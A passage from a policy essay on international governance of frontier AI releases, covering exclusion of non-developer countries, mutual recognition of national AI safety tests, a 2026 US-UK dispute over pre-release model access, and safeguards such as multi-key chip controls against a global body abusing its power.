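The main objection to a small group is that it would exclude most of the people its decisions affect. Kenya, for example, would have no vote on a model that the United States and China approved, even though the model could harm it. Excluding other countries could also make the decisions worse, because the host countries, like the developers, would receive a larger share of the gains from a release than of the losses from a disaster.

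The Basel Committee's history is a reason to distrust promises to admit other countries later. The committee didn't admit Brazil, China or India until 2009, after a financial crisis and 35 years of work. A founding agreement on AI could set a date for admitting new members and give some seats from the start to countries without frontier developers. Delegates from those countries would need votes and enough technical help to understand the evidence. The 22 leaders who signed the call published by the President of Finland want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That would be a first step, but it wouldn't give those countries a vote.

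### Accepting another country's tests

Countries could also let their national reviewers rely on each other's tests instead of creating a new authority. If Britain's AI Security Institute had spent three weeks testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, a French regulator could use those results and spend its own time testing whether the model can help with hacking. The developer would face fewer duplicate tests, and poorer countries could use results from tests they couldn't afford to run.

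The outcome depends heavily on which decisions the countries agree to recognise. If each of seven regulators had to accept any approval by the others, the most optimistic one would decide for all of them, and the 52% chance of releasing a harmful system would return. If each had to accept any refusal, the most pessimistic one would decide, blocking just over half of the good systems. The regulators would do better to share findings and then vote, or at least to decide separately.

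Since 2019 the American FDA has been able to rely on drug factory inspections by every EU country's regulator, but it still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. The FDA first had to assess each of those regulators, which took several years. AI reviewers would also have to assess one another before relying on each other's results. Some should keep repeating one another's tests, because a mistake by one reviewer would otherwise spread to every country that relied on its results.

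One government can easily interrupt this kind of cooperation, as the United States did in the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped the institute from reviewing Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed its policy in October after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked how long the new arrangement would last, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

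Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and is a close ally of the United States, so a regulator in Nairobi would have even less chance of getting a model back. Recognition therefore needs to come with a binding right of access, ideally written into the host country's law. Without it, the host government can decide which foreign reviewers see a model, and when.

Mutual recognition also leaves out countries with no reviewer of their own. They could read the results but would have no say in which dangers the tests covered. The developers' home countries could share some of the testing work with them. For instance, Kenyan specialists could test whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili, which reviewers in London might not think to check.

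### A body that could block every rival

A body strong enough to solve all these problems would itself be dangerous. If it could stop every developer except one, that developer would have no competitors, and the people who controlled it might use its models to spy on opponents, win wars or stay in power. Someone would also hold the keys that control the chips, and an official who could use them to stop a forbidden training run might also be able to shut down chips that another country's hospitals rely on.

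The economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) offers a more serious version of Trump's complaint about a "globalist scheme". Caplan argues that freer countries have helped to undermine dictatorships, because people can compare their lives with those abroad. A world government would remove both that comparison and outside pressure, so tyranny could last much longer. A body that rules only on AI releases would have much less power than a world government, but it could move in that direction if AI became essential to every army and economy and the body could decide who was allowed to have it.

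Baker and colleagues warn that their methods of verification need guardrails against abuse and concentration of power. Several would be fairly easy to write into a founding agreement:

- The body could refuse releases but could not build or operate frontier models itself.
- It could act only on named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and never on a model's political opinions.
- It would have to apply the same tests to every member's developers, publish its reasons and allow an appeal to separate judges.
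- No single country could disable chips. The command would need digital keys held by several members, including rivals.

The last safeguard could work like a bank vault that opens only with several keys. If seven members each held a key and five were needed, no alliance of four could shut down a rival. But three members could also protect a developer that was breaking the rules by withholding their keys. Giving the United States and China a veto would similarly make it harder for others to use the body against either country, but also harder to stop a dangerous release by one of their developers.

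Members could also guard against abuse by having the body's powers expire, for example after five years, unless most members voted to renew them. But developers who wanted fewer restrictions would have a reason to lobby against renewal, and the controls could lapse just as the models became more dangerous. Members could reduce that risk by letting only the power to refuse releases expire and continuing inspections, so that they would still know what each developer was building.
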